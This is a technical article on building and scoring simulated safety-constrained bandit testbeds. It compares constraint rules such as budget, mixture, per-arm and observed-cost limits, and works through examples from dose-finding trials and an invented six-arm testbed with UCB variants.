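# Simulated bandit testbeds for safe exploration: how to build them, score them and read their results

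## What a safe-exploration testbed is for

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm, the learner, repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the outcome of its pick. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best. Each option is an arm, and picking it once is a pull or a play. In the safety-constrained version, every pull produces two numbers, a reward and a cost that measures harm. The learner must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit.

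A safe-exploration testbed is a simulated bandit, or a family of them. The designer sets the reward and cost distributions, hides them from the learner, and uses them to count the learner's mistakes.

### Why a learner has to try what it does not know

In each round, the learner pulls one arm and receives a random draw from that arm's distribution. It does not see what the other arms would have given. An arm's mean is the value that the average of its outcomes approaches over many pulls. Its variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the same scatter in the units of the outcomes.

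The learner can estimate an arm's mean reward only by pulling it, so it has no estimate for an arm it has never pulled. It therefore has to use some rounds to try arms that may turn out to be poor (exploration) and the rest to pull the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds compared with pulling the best arm every time.

In *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, Wolf (2025) simulated a million rounds with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9, and otherwise 0. A learner that picks at random in half of all rounds will pull the worse arm about 250,000 times. Each of those pulls loses 0.1 on average, so the total loss, or regret, should be about 25,000. The simulated average was 25,002. When the learner picked at random in only one round out of 200, regret fell to 423. But exploring too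 little is also dangerous, since a learner that settles on the wrong arm early and stays there loses close to 100,000.

### Exploring when mistakes do harm

A dose-finding trial is a typical example. Each candidate dose is an arm and each patient is a round. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, explain why doctors running an early cancer trial cannot spread patients evenly over the doses and compare the results. Patients on the highest doses would suffer severe toxicity, patients on the lowest would receive a treatment that does not work, and there are often very few patients. So the next patient's dose has to depend on what happened to the previous patients.

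The drug's benefit is the reward and its side effects are the cost. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) states the problem in these terms and requires toxicity to stay below a set threshold, though its model uses a continuous range of doses instead of separate arms. An arm is safe if its mean cost is at or below the threshold. Other safety rules are possible, but this one is the simplest to begin with.

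Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, built a testbed on figures from a published trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug:

| Dose | Efficacy rate (reward) | Infection rate (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 |

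They set the threshold at 0.21. The 300 mg dose works best but is unsafe because its mean cost exceeds the threshold by 0.083 (its safety gap). The best safe dose is 75 mg. The 150 mg dose is also safe, but its mean cost is only 0.001 below the threshold, and its mean reward is 0.004 below that of the 75 mg dose (its reward gap). Gaps this small are very hard to detect from data.

Safe exploration means finding out which arms are good without breaking the safety rule along the way. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which deals with control problems rather than bandits, distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every policy used during learning to be safe, as well as the final one. This matters in a clinical trial because an unsafe treatment can harm early patients as much as later ones.

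Taken strictly, though, the demand is impossible to meet if results from one arm carry no information about the others, because pulling an arm is then the only way to discover that it is harmful. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the arms are related. Toxicity usually rises with dose, for example, so if one dose causes only mild side effects, a slightly higher one is a reasonable risk. Another approach, which Chen and colleagues describe and criticise, is to tell the learner in advance that one arm is safe (a fallback arm) and let it try unknown arms only with a probability low enough to keep the expected harm under the threshold. Chen and colleagues instead accept some pulls of unsafe arms and prove that the expected number grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds roughly the same number of unsafe pulls.

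### Why simulate

In a real trial, nobody learns the true rates of harm. Suppose the safety threshold is 30% and a dose harms half of all patients. If five patients receive it, there is a 19% chance that at most one is harmed, which would make the dose look acceptable. A dose that harms only 20% of patients has a 26% chance of harming at least two out of five, which would make it look unsafe. Nobody could detect either mistake from the trial's records. In a simulation, the designer sets the true rates at 50% and 20%, so every use of the first dose counts as a violation, a breach of the safety rule, whether or not that simulated patient is harmed.

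Simulation also allows repetition. Aziz and colleagues simulated trials with six doses, 36 patients and a target toxicity of 0.30, and repeated each one 2,000 times. They defined the correct dose as the one with toxicity closest to the target, whether above or below it, which is a different goal from finding the best arm under a limit. In one scenario the true toxicities were 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, so the fourth dose was correct. The continual reassessment method, an established design that refits a model of toxicity as results arrive, recommended that dose in 53.9% of the runs. They also tested a simple version of Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. This version ignored the ordering of the doses and recommended the correct one in 20.2% of the runs, compared with about 17% for random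 guessing. A single real trial of this size would have produced only one recommendation, with no way to tell whether it was right.

A testbed can also run for far more rounds than would be practical in reality. Chen and colleagues ran their arthritis testbed for about 50,000 rounds and averaged over 500 runs, or about 25 million simulated patients for each algorithm. They needed runs that long because the gaps were so small. They expected that lowering the threshold to 0.20, which would make the 150 mg dose slightly unsafe, would require 100,000 rounds just to bring that dose below about a third of all pulls.

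The borrowed efficacy and infection rates are estimates from a finite number of patients, but the simulation treats them as exact. So 75 mg is certainly the best safe arm in the testbed, though it may not be the best safe dose of the drug.

Finally, mistakes made in a simulation don't hurt anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, points out that doing more exploration in simulation leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but warns that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. It also suggests a suite of toy environments with traps for careless learners. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small simulated environments, defends simple tests as minimal safety checks because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated setting, where testing is much harder. This argument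 seems right about algorithms that fail, but it gives much less reason to trust one that passes.

A bandit also lacks the kind of traps that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes, which have enough of a pattern that a clever learner could predict them. When the arms are unrelated, there is no pattern to find, so the test can only measure how quickly a learner recognises harm after encountering it and how reliably the learner avoids it afterwards.

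### A testbed with six arms

For bandits without costs, a researcher can start from existing software. Besson's *SMPyBandits*, an open-source simulator released in 2018, provides more than 65 algorithms for a single learner and by default repeats a fixed problem many times, for instance 1,000. Besson mentions no cost limits in the overview of SMPyBandits. Wolf's Bandit Playground compares eight algorithms under identical conditions but scores only rewards.

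Safe reinforcement learning, the wider field in which actions can also change the situation the learner faces next, has shared benchmarks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) contributes a set of industrial planning problems and describes earlier libraries such as OmniSafe, and *CRAX* (2026) is more recent. Searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no shared suite for constrained bandits, though one may exist, perhaps in a personal code repository.

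Instead, researchers mostly build their own small instances. Chen and colleagues use three to five arms. Aziz and colleagues use six doses, and *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2022) tests its designs on six scenarios. This makes results hard to compare across papers, because an algorithm's ranking can depend on the instance. The problem is old and arises even without costs. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, found that empirical evidence for popular algorithms was generally scarce and that most algorithms' performance varied dramatically with the problem's parameters.

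The six-arm testbed below is an invented example of the same kind. It has no published results, and every figure for it is calculated from the table. The threshold is 0.30 and a run lasts 10,000 rounds. Rewards follow Beta distributions, so they lie between 0 and 1. Costs are independent of the rewards and are either 0 or 1, so an arm's mean cost is the probability that a pull does harm.

| Arm | Mean reward | Reward standard deviation | Mean cost | What it tests |
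|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | The answer: can the learner find the best safe arm? |
| B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A close rival: can the learner tell two good arms apart? |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A noisy poor arm: does a lucky streak mislead the learner? |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | C's quiet twin: how much of the trouble with C comes from noise? |
| E | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Tempting but unsafe: will the learner give up reward to avoid harm? |
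| F | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | The fallback: does the learner stay with the arm it knows to be safe for too long? |

A learner that knew this table would pull A in every round and could expect a total reward of 6,000, along with 2,000 harmful outcomes. None of those outcomes is a violation under the rule used here, because A's mean cost is below the threshold, which is the highest rate of harm the designer will tolerate from a safe arm.

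Always pulling B would give a regret of 300, since B earns 0.03 less per round than the best safe arm. C and D would each give a regret of 1,000 over a full run, and the fallback, F, would give 3,000, although F would also cut the expected number of harmful outcomes to 500. E, the one unsafe arm, earns 8,000, which is 2,000 more than the best safe arm. Plain subtraction gives it a regret of minus 2,000 and makes it look like the best choice, even though it produces 5,000 harmful outcomes. A testbed that counts harmful outcomes therefore has to report violations beside regret, or build the penalty for unsafe pulls into the regret, as Chen and colleagues do.

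### The designer's decisions, in order

The safety rule comes first because the right choice of arm depends on it. A is the right choice only if each arm has to be safe on its own. If the rule only limits the average cost over a run, some mixture of A and E earns more than A alone.

After choosing the rule, the designer sets the rewards by deciding how close the rival arms should be and how much noise to add. The designer then sets the costs and uses these numbers to calculate the answer key, which is the arm, or mixture of arms, that is best under the rule. It helps to calculate the key before running anything, since a mistake in it would make correct choices look like errors.

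It makes sense to choose the algorithms only after that, because some require a fallback arm and others target a different safety rule. The designer then fixes the number of rounds and repetitions and decides what to count. A learner that must name the best safe arm at the end of a trial needs a different score from one that must treat every patient well during the trial. Finally, the designer decides how much to claim from the result, given that they picked the arms, the gaps and the noise.

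## Choosing the rule that defines a safe choice

Some researchers who study constrained bandits limit the total harm over a whole run, while others limit the risk in every round. An algorithm can keep total harm under its limit and still exceed the per-round risk limit in thousands of rounds.

### Five rules and their formulas

Suppose a run lasts n rounds. In round t the learner pulls arm Aₜ and observes the cost Cₜ. Each arm a has a mean reward r(a) and a mean cost c(a), and the threshold is τ.

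| Rule | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The costs of the whole run stay within a fixed total | C₁ + … + Cₙ ≤ τn |
| Mixture | In every round, the learner's random choice of arm has an expected cost within the threshold | Σₐ pₜ(a) c(a) ≤ τ |
| Per-arm | In every round, the arm pulled has a mean cost within the threshold | c(Aₜ) ≤ τ |
| Observed-cost | In every round, the cost that occurs is unlikely to exceed the threshold | P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ |
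| Reward floor | After every round, total expected reward is at least a set share of what a default arm would have earned | r(A₁) + … + r(Aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) r₀ t |

The budget rule comes from "bandits with knapsacks", a problem in which every pull uses up part of a limited supply. Chen and colleagues restate it for safety. In the strict version, which they credit to Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2013), the total cost C₁ + … + Cₙ must not exceed the budget τn. Agrawal and Devanur (2014) allow the total to exceed the budget but try to keep the excess, max(0, C₁ + … + Cₙ − τn), small.

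*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) uses the mixture rule. In each round the learner gives every arm a probability pₜ(a) and draws one arm according to those probabilities. The limit applies to the arms' mean costs averaged with those probabilities, so the chosen arm may have a mean cost well above the threshold.

The per-arm rule, used by Chen and colleagues, requires every arm the learner pulls to be safe on its own, so pulling safe arms cannot make up for pulling an unsafe one. The observed-cost rule, from Dragazis and Pacchiano, applies to the outcome instead of the mean, and the designer tolerates a bad outcome with probability at most δ.

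The reward floor comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) and involves no costs. Here r₀ is the mean reward of a default arm, and α is the share of that arm's reward that the learner may give up while it experiments.

### Two arms under all five rules

Chen and colleagues use an example with two arms to show how much the choice of rule matters. The harmless arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and a mean cost of 0, while the harmful arm has a mean reward and mean cost of 1. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so every pull of the harmful arm does the maximum harm. Chen and colleagues do not give the threshold a specific value, and the figures below set it at 0.3.

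Under the mixture rule, a learner that pulls the harmful arm with probability p has an expected cost of p and an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.5p. It should therefore set p to the threshold, 0.3, which gives an expected reward of 0.65 a round. Under the per-arm rule, the learner may pull only the harmless arm, so its expected reward is at most 0.5 a round.

| Rule | Best play | Reward per round | Pulls of the harmful arm in 10,000 rounds |
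|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Harmful arm in 3,000 rounds, in any order | 0.65 | 3,000 |
| Mixture | Harmful arm with probability 0.3 in every round | 0.65 | About 3,000 |
| Per-arm | Harmless arm always | 0.50 | 0 |
| Observed-cost, applied to each arm separately | Harmless arm always | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward floor, with the harmless arm as default | Harmful arm always | 1.00 | 10,000 |

A learner that plays perfectly under one rule can score badly under another. Chen and colleagues add 0.7 to the regret for each pull of the harmful arm, because its mean cost exceeds the threshold by that amount. The ideal player under the mixture rule would therefore have a regret of about 2,100 on their measure. The ideal player under the per-arm rule, scored against the best mixture, would have a regret of 1,500 because its reward is 0.15 lower in each of 10,000 rounds.

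The qualification in the observed-cost row matters when the probability in the formula includes the learner's random choice of arm. In that case, a tolerance of 5% lets the learner pull the harmful arm in 5% of rounds, for an average reward of 0.525. A designer can prevent this by requiring each arm to meet the limit separately.

### When harm averages out across rounds

The budget rule makes sense when only the total matters. For example, a company can use a lot of money or electricity in one week and less in the next without anyone being worse off.

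However, the rule doesn't limit when the harm occurs. In the two-arm example, the learner could pull the harmful arm in each of the first 3,000 rounds and never again. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that under a knapsack budget the permitted actions depend on the history of the run, whereas their mixture rule applies separately to each round. Under the mixture rule, 7,000 careful rounds don't allow the learner to cause more harm in the next one. The rule therefore suits harms that can be averaged over many users but shouldn't pile up in one period.

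*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) studies reinforcement learning, which reduces to a constrained bandit when the learner's situation never changes. Its bandit test has two arms. Arm one has a higher mean reward, but its mean cost is above the limit, and the best policy is a mixture that pulls arm one with probability 0.75 and arm two with probability 0.25.

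This split follows from the arms' mean costs and the limit τ. If the higher-cost arm has mean cost c₁ and the lower-cost arm has mean cost c₂, the largest permitted share of the higher-cost arm is (τ − c₂)/(c₁ − c₂). For example, mean costs of 0.6 and 0.2 with a limit of 0.5 would give 0.3/0.4, or 75%. When the higher-cost arm also has the higher mean reward, as here, the learner should use all of that share.

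A test like this can expose a learner that always settles on a single arm, because settling on arm one breaks the limit and settling on arm two needlessly gives up reward. Under the per-arm rule, though, arm two would be the correct choice, and a learner that found the 75/25 mixture would be playing an unsafe arm in three rounds out of four.

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm began by choosing each arm with equal probability. This was safe because it used arm one less than 75% of the time. So under the mixture rule, the safe starting point that many algorithms need can be a mixture that includes an unsafe arm. During learning, arm one's average share of the pulls never rose above 75%. That average could stay within the limit even if some rounds used a riskier mixture, so their proof that the policy stays within the limit at every step, with high probability, is better evidence of safety.

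Mixtures are not much harder to handle than single arms. The designer can find the best mixture by solving a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards while keeping a weighted sum of costs under the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues show that with m limits there is always a best mixture of at most m + 1 arms. With a single cost limit, the designer therefore only has to consider single arms and pairs, however many arms the testbed contains.

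### When each round is a different patient

Averaging is much harder to defend when the harm falls on a different person each time. Chen and colleagues argue that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good in a clinical trial. A patient who receives the harmful dose gains nothing from someone else receiving the placebo.

A fair objection is that the per-arm rule, at a threshold of 0.3, permits a treatment with a mean cost of 0.3 but forbids the 30% mixture, although both give a patient the same expected cost before the draw.

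Once the learner has enough data, a doctor who has drawn the harmful arm knows that this treatment will harm this patient and that a harmless alternative exists. If a treatment instead harms 30% of people at random, nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed. This difference seems like a good enough reason to prefer the per-arm rule in medicine, but probably not when the harm is a lost subscriber.

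Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, list both kinds of case as applications of the per-arm rule: a drug that relieves a symptom but has side effects, and an app whose notifications keep customers engaged but may annoy some into opting out. They also study the mixture rule because, they say, the stricter per-arm rule often produces overly conservative strategies. In the two-arm example, relaxing the rule raises the reward by 30%. The app's owner might reasonably accept that trade, since the company cares about how many customers it loses overall.

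The per-arm rule has a strict and a soft form. The strict form, which the 2024 paper uses, requires that, with high probability, every arm pulled from the first round onwards has a mean cost within the threshold. The learner therefore needs a fallback for its first pull.

Chen and colleagues use the soft form, which charges for unsafe pulls instead of forbidding them. Their regret adds up the following quantity over all rounds, where r* is the mean reward of the best safe arm:

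max(r* − r(Aₜ), c(Aₜ) − τ)

The penalty for each pull is the larger of the reward gap and the safety gap. In Chen and colleagues' arthritis testbed, the penalty for the 300 mg dose is its safety gap of 0.083, and its extra benefit earns no credit. The penalty for the 25 mg dose is its reward gap of 0.129, which is larger than its safety gap of 0.049. Small safety breaches add little penalty under this rule. Chen and colleagues argue that slightly more nausea than desired is an acceptable risk for a few patients if it helps to find an effective dose. A designer who disagrees, perhaps because the side effect is permanent, needs the strict form.

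It would be convenient if an algorithm built for the mixture rule also behaved well under the per-arm rule whenever the two rules have the same right answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with four arms and a cost limit of 0.5:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Arm 3 is the best choice under both rules, since no mixture can earn more than 0.6. Chen and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds and averaged over 100 runs. An algorithm designed for the budget rule and another designed for the mixture rule each pulled the unsafe arm at least 8,000 times. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm pulled it about 550 times. They attribute the difference to the other two algorithms having to search among all possible mixtures, which takes far more exploration than searching among four arms.

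In a variant of the test, arm 3's mean reward was 0.5, so every arm's reward equalled its cost. Any mixture with an expected cost of 0.5 therefore earned 0.5, including arm 3 alone and an even split between arms 2 and 4. Playing only the safe arm gave the algorithms built for mixtures no advantage, and their unsafe pulls grew in proportion to the length of the run.

Chen and colleagues scored the other algorithms on a rule they were not designed to follow, so these results do not show that the algorithms were bad at their own task. An algorithm can make 8,000 pulls of arm 4 and still keep its average cost below 0.5. The results are a good reason to check which rule an algorithm was built for before comparing it with others, even when the answer key would be the same.

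### When a single bad outcome matters

The per-arm rule uses only an arm's mean cost, which doesn't show how much individual costs vary. Suppose two arms have normally distributed costs with a mean of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.30. Under this rule they are equally safe, even if one has a standard deviation of 0.02 and exceeds the threshold in about 0.6% of pulls, while the other has a standard deviation of 0.10 and exceeds it in about 31%.

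Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that this becomes a serious problem when the action affects the scatter as well as the mean. Driving faster makes a car's behaviour less predictable, for instance, and a larger dose can make a patient's response more variable. In their model, a dose is safe if it satisfies

g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where m is the patient's mean toxicity at full dose, κ bounds the size of the noise, and g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. The square-root term is a safety margin that grows as the designer tolerates fewer bad outcomes. Lowering the dose shrinks both the mean and the noise, so the learner can always find some dose that meets the condition. It doesn't need a fallback, since a dose of zero is safe.

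A bandit with separate arms has no such adjustable setting, and it may have no arm that satisfies the safety rule. The designer can check this exactly by calculating, from each arm's cost distribution, how often a pull would exceed the threshold.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost. Across ten thresholds, the baseline exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, while their algorithm did so in 0.02%. They acknowledge that a direct comparison is not entirely appropriate, because the baseline was never meant to control individual outcomes. Still, the figures give an idea of how often individual outcomes can exceed the limit when an algorithm controls only the mean.

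Even the observed-cost rule does not prevent every bad outcome. A tolerance of 5% permits about 500 of them in a run of 10,000 rounds. If rounds are independent, a 95% chance of having none requires δ to be about one in 200,000. In the dose formula, this roughly doubles the safety margin, from 2.4κ to 4.9κ, which forces the learner to use lower doses. If one bad outcome would be a catastrophe, the designer should set δ based on the acceptable chance of any bad outcome in the whole run.

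The phrase "with high probability" means different things in descriptions of the per-arm rule and the observed-cost rule. In the strict per-arm rule, the guarantee bounds the chance that the learner misjudges a mean cost and pulls an unsafe arm. In the observed-cost rule, δ covers the randomness of the outcome, which remains even when the learner knows everything about the arm. Dragazis and Pacchiano use a separate symbol, δ′, for the chance of an estimation error.

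When costs can only be 0 or 1, the rule's threshold has no effect, because every harmful outcome exceeds any threshold between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to c(Aₜ) ≤ δ. In the six-arm testbed, even arm A would exceed the threshold in 20% of its pulls. To test this rule properly, a designer should use costs that vary in size.

### When the danger is earning too little

Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The harm is low reward, so the limit is a minimum on the running total of reward.

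The floor lets the learner build up a surplus by pulling the default arm and then use it to explore. Suppose the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1, as in one of Wu and colleagues' simulations. The learner then has to average at least 0.45 per pull. Each pull of the default arm adds 0.05 to the surplus on average, and each pull of an arm with a mean reward of 0.4 removes 0.05. At the start, the learner has no data on the other arms and has to allow for a reward of zero, which would use up 0.45. It therefore needs nine default pulls before it can try another arm.

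Wu and colleagues prove that checking the floor only at the end of the run would not improve the regret that an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. In their simulations, however, an algorithm checked only at the end had a significant advantage, because it could explore early and make up the losses later. A company that needs cash every month couldn't use such an algorithm.

A reward floor does not protect against an arm that gives high reward but causes harm. In the two-arm example, it leads the learner to pull the harmful arm in every round. The rule belongs in a safety testbed only if low reward is itself the harm, as when a new treatment might work less well than the standard one.

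In a cost-subsidy bandit, the learner looks for the cheapest arm whose reward meets a floor, instead of the usual most rewarding arm whose cost stays under a limit. Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan (2025), in *Pairwise Elimination with Instance-Dependent Guarantees for Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, describe three ways to set the floor: a fixed number, a share of a particular arm's mean reward, or a share of the best arm's mean reward. Their example is an advertiser choosing between doorstep visits, automated phone calls and email. Suppose the response rates are 10%, 8.5% and 5%. If the advertiser wants at least 80% of the best rate, the floor is 8% and phone calls are the cheapest option that meets it. If the floor is fixed at 4%, email is enough.

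They score cost and reward separately. Cost regret adds up how much more the chosen arms cost than the correct arm, and quality regret adds up how far their mean rewards fall below the floor. Neither score can go down, so a learner can't offset poor choices with excellent ones and still look good on average. Chen and colleagues object to the same kind of averaging in clinical trials.

*Cost-Ordered Feasibility for Multi-Armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy* (Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan, 2026) concentrates on a floor set by the best arm's reward. The learner has to estimate this floor because the best arm is unknown. One application is sending each query to the cheapest language model that is good enough. If the floor is 80% of the best arm's reward, the learner can rule out a cheap candidate by finding a single arm for which 80% of the reward is more than the candidate's. To accept the candidate,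 it has to compare it with every more expensive arm.

In both papers the learner knows each arm's cost in advance and has to learn only the rewards. This is reasonable for prices but not for side effects, so a safety testbed would have to hide the costs too. Neither paper sets an upper limit on cost. In the arthritis testbed, with a floor at 80% of the best efficacy rate, the least harmful qualifying dose would be 75 mg, which Chen and colleagues' threshold also selects. With a floor at 90%, only the 300 mg dose qualifies, and it has the highest infection rate of any dose.

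## Setting the rewards: best, near-best and high-variance arms

Under the per-arm rule, arm A is the right choice in the six-arm testbed. The other safe arms mostly determine how hard it is to find. A, B, C and D share one cost distribution, so a learner that treats them differently must be responding to their rewards.

### How many pulls separate two arms

Suppose a learner pulls two arms n times each and compares their average rewards. If the arms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, chance typically shifts the difference between the averages by one standard error:

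√((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, use the same quantity to test whether a new version of a web page beats the current one. A cautious standard is to require a true gap of three standard errors, because the worse arm then comes out ahead only about once in 740 comparisons. Setting the gap equal to three standard errors and solving for n gives

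n = 9(s₁² + s₂²)/gap²

For A against B, this is 9 × (0.01 + 0.01)/0.0009, or 200 pulls of each arm. The last two columns below give results for a learner that pulls each arm only ten times, then plays whichever looks better for the rest of the 10,000 rounds.

| Pair | Gap | Pulls of each arm needed | Chance that A looks worse after ten pulls each | Average loss from committing then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
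| A and B | 0.03 | 200 | 25% | 75 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 153 | 22% | 220 |
| A and D | 0.10 | 18 | 1% | 13 |

The percentages treat the averages as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation for C.

B misleads the learner most often but does less damage than C, because each pull of B loses only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues note that separating the best arm from a very close second usually takes very many samples for a small improvement. Some researchers therefore accept any arm within a set distance of the best. A designer who does the same should say so in advance, because a score that counts only pulls of the best arm treats B and D as equally bad, although each pull of D loses more than three times as much.

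The formula also shows when a near-best arm is too close to the best to be useful. If B's gap were 0.003, the learner would need 20,000 pulls of each arm, but the run has only 10,000 rounds. Even a learner that ignored the other four arms and split the run evenly between A and B could not meet the three-standard-error threshold for a gap below 0.006. A real learner needs more data than the formula gives, because it doesn't know the standard deviations and compares the arms many times instead of once.

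C has the same mean as D, so the difference between 153 pulls and 18 comes entirely from noise. If a lucky start gives C an average of 0.70 over its first ten pulls, ten more at its true mean bring the average down to 0.60, level with A. A learner that keeps updating its averages therefore tends to correct its overestimate of C quickly, whereas one that has committed to C loses about 1,000 over the run.

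### Setting the mean and the noise separately

Rewards of 0 or 1 are the easiest to simulate, but they don't allow two arms with the same mean and different variances, like C and D. If an arm pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, its mean is p. Its squared distance from the mean is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages to p(1 − p), so the mean determines the variance. Every 0-or-1 arm with a mean of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so C and D would be the same arm.

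Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022), in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification*, needed to set the two separately because they were looking for the best arm whose variance stays below a limit. They used Beta distributions, which have two adjustable parameters. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, their conversion amounts to calculating

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

and then using km and k(1 − m) as the parameters. For A, k is 0.24/0.01 − 1 = 23, which gives 13.8 and 9.2.

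| Arm | Mean | Standard deviation | k | Beta parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 23 | 13.8, 9.2 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 23.5 | 13.4, 10.1 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5625 | 0.281, 0.281 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 24 | 12, 12 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.10 | 15 | 12, 3 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20 | 6, 14 |

The method works only if k is positive, so the variance must be less than m(1 − m). The standard deviation must therefore be below 0.5 for an arm with a mean of 0.5, and below 0.3 for an arm with a mean of 0.9. When k is small, the rewards cluster near 0 and 1. Nearly 60% of C's rewards fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, while most of A's lie between 0.4 and 0.8. This is why the normal approximation is poor for C when the sample is small.

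Changing the noise can also change the mean when the designer holds a third quantity fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran a test in which worse treatments had larger variances, and two older methods that rank treatments by average reward fell well behind as the differences in variance grew. But Zhang and colleagues had fixed each treatment's z value, roughly its lead over the control divided by the combined standard deviation, so making a treatment noisier also raised its mean.

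At one of Zhang and colleagues' noise levels, the first treatment has a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of about 0.45, while the fourth has a standard deviation of 5 and a higher mean of about 0.51. These means leave out a constant that would only widen the difference. The first treatment is still the right choice for their goal, which is to find a treatment likely to pass a later test. But the older methods partly targeted a different arm, so their decline doesn't show how badly noise harms a learner designed to find the highest mean.

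### When the confidence bonus is too large

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms guard against early bad luck by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulling the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an arm collects pulls and grows slowly with time, so a neglected arm is eventually pulled again. In the original version, the bonus doesn't depend on how noisy an arm's rewards are. Variance-aware versions estimate each arm's variance from its rewards and give lower-variance arms a smaller bonus.

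*UCB-min* (Izri, Groz and Maniu, 2026) sets out the main formulas. Here t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, v is the arm's observed variance and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The last two columns estimate how many times a learner using each bonus would pull D or C in 10,000 rounds if A were the only other arm. The calculation assumes every average equals its true mean and sets the two arms' totals equal at the end.

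| Algorithm | Bonus | Pulls of D | Pulls of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(2 ln t / N) | 880 | 880 |
| UCB-V | √(2v ln t / N) + 3 ln t / N | 330 | 670 |
| UCB-Tuned | √((ln t / N) × min(¼, v + √(2 ln t / N))) | 200 | 200 |
| Known standard deviation s | s√(2 ln t / N) | 17 | 270 |

UCB's bonus is far too large for an arm with little noise, such as D. UCB pulls D about 880 times, although 18 pulls of each arm would be enough to separate D from A by three standard errors. Those pulls lose about 88 in reward, compared with less than 2 for a bonus that matches D's noise.

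Estimating the variance removes only part of this waste. UCB-V has a second term, 3 ln t / N, which protects against a misleading variance estimate and doesn't depend on the noise at all. For D, it makes up nearly 80% of the bonus. The same thing appears in the guarantee that *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) restates, in which the expected regret from a suboptimal arm is at most a constant times

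(variance/gap + 1) × ln T

where T is the number of rounds. For D, the variance divided by the gap is 0.1, so the 1 matters ten times as much. For C, the ratio is 1.6 and the noise matters more. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) remarks that bounds of the type UCB-V uses tend to be conservative in practice.

Surprisingly, UCB-Tuned gives C and D the same number of pulls. Its variance estimate includes a safety margin, and near the end of the run that margin raises the estimates for both arms to the formula's ceiling of ¼ unless the learner has pulled D more than about 320 times. So a designer could run a variance-aware algorithm on C and D for 10,000 rounds and see little sign that it responds to variance.

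### When the confidence bonus is too small

Suppose a learner uses the formula in the last row with s = 0.10 for every arm. This suits A, B and D, but it gives C only a quarter of the bonus it needs for its noise. The mistake does little harm in the six-arm testbed because C is a poor arm. If C's early rewards are high, further pulls reveal this, and if they are low, the learner abandons C too soon but loses nothing.

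A learner with s = 0.10 can settle on the wrong arm when the noisy arm is the best one. A designer can test this by swapping the standard deviations of A and C, so that A has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.40 (Beta parameters 0.3 and 0.2). In roughly 2% of runs, A will then average 0.35 or less over its first ten pulls. Even at round 10,000, the bonus adds only 0.136 to that average, for a total of about 0.49, well below B's mean of 0.57. The learner therefore probably settles on B, never pulls A again and loses about 300 in total reward. With s = 0.40, it would return to A within a few dozen rounds.

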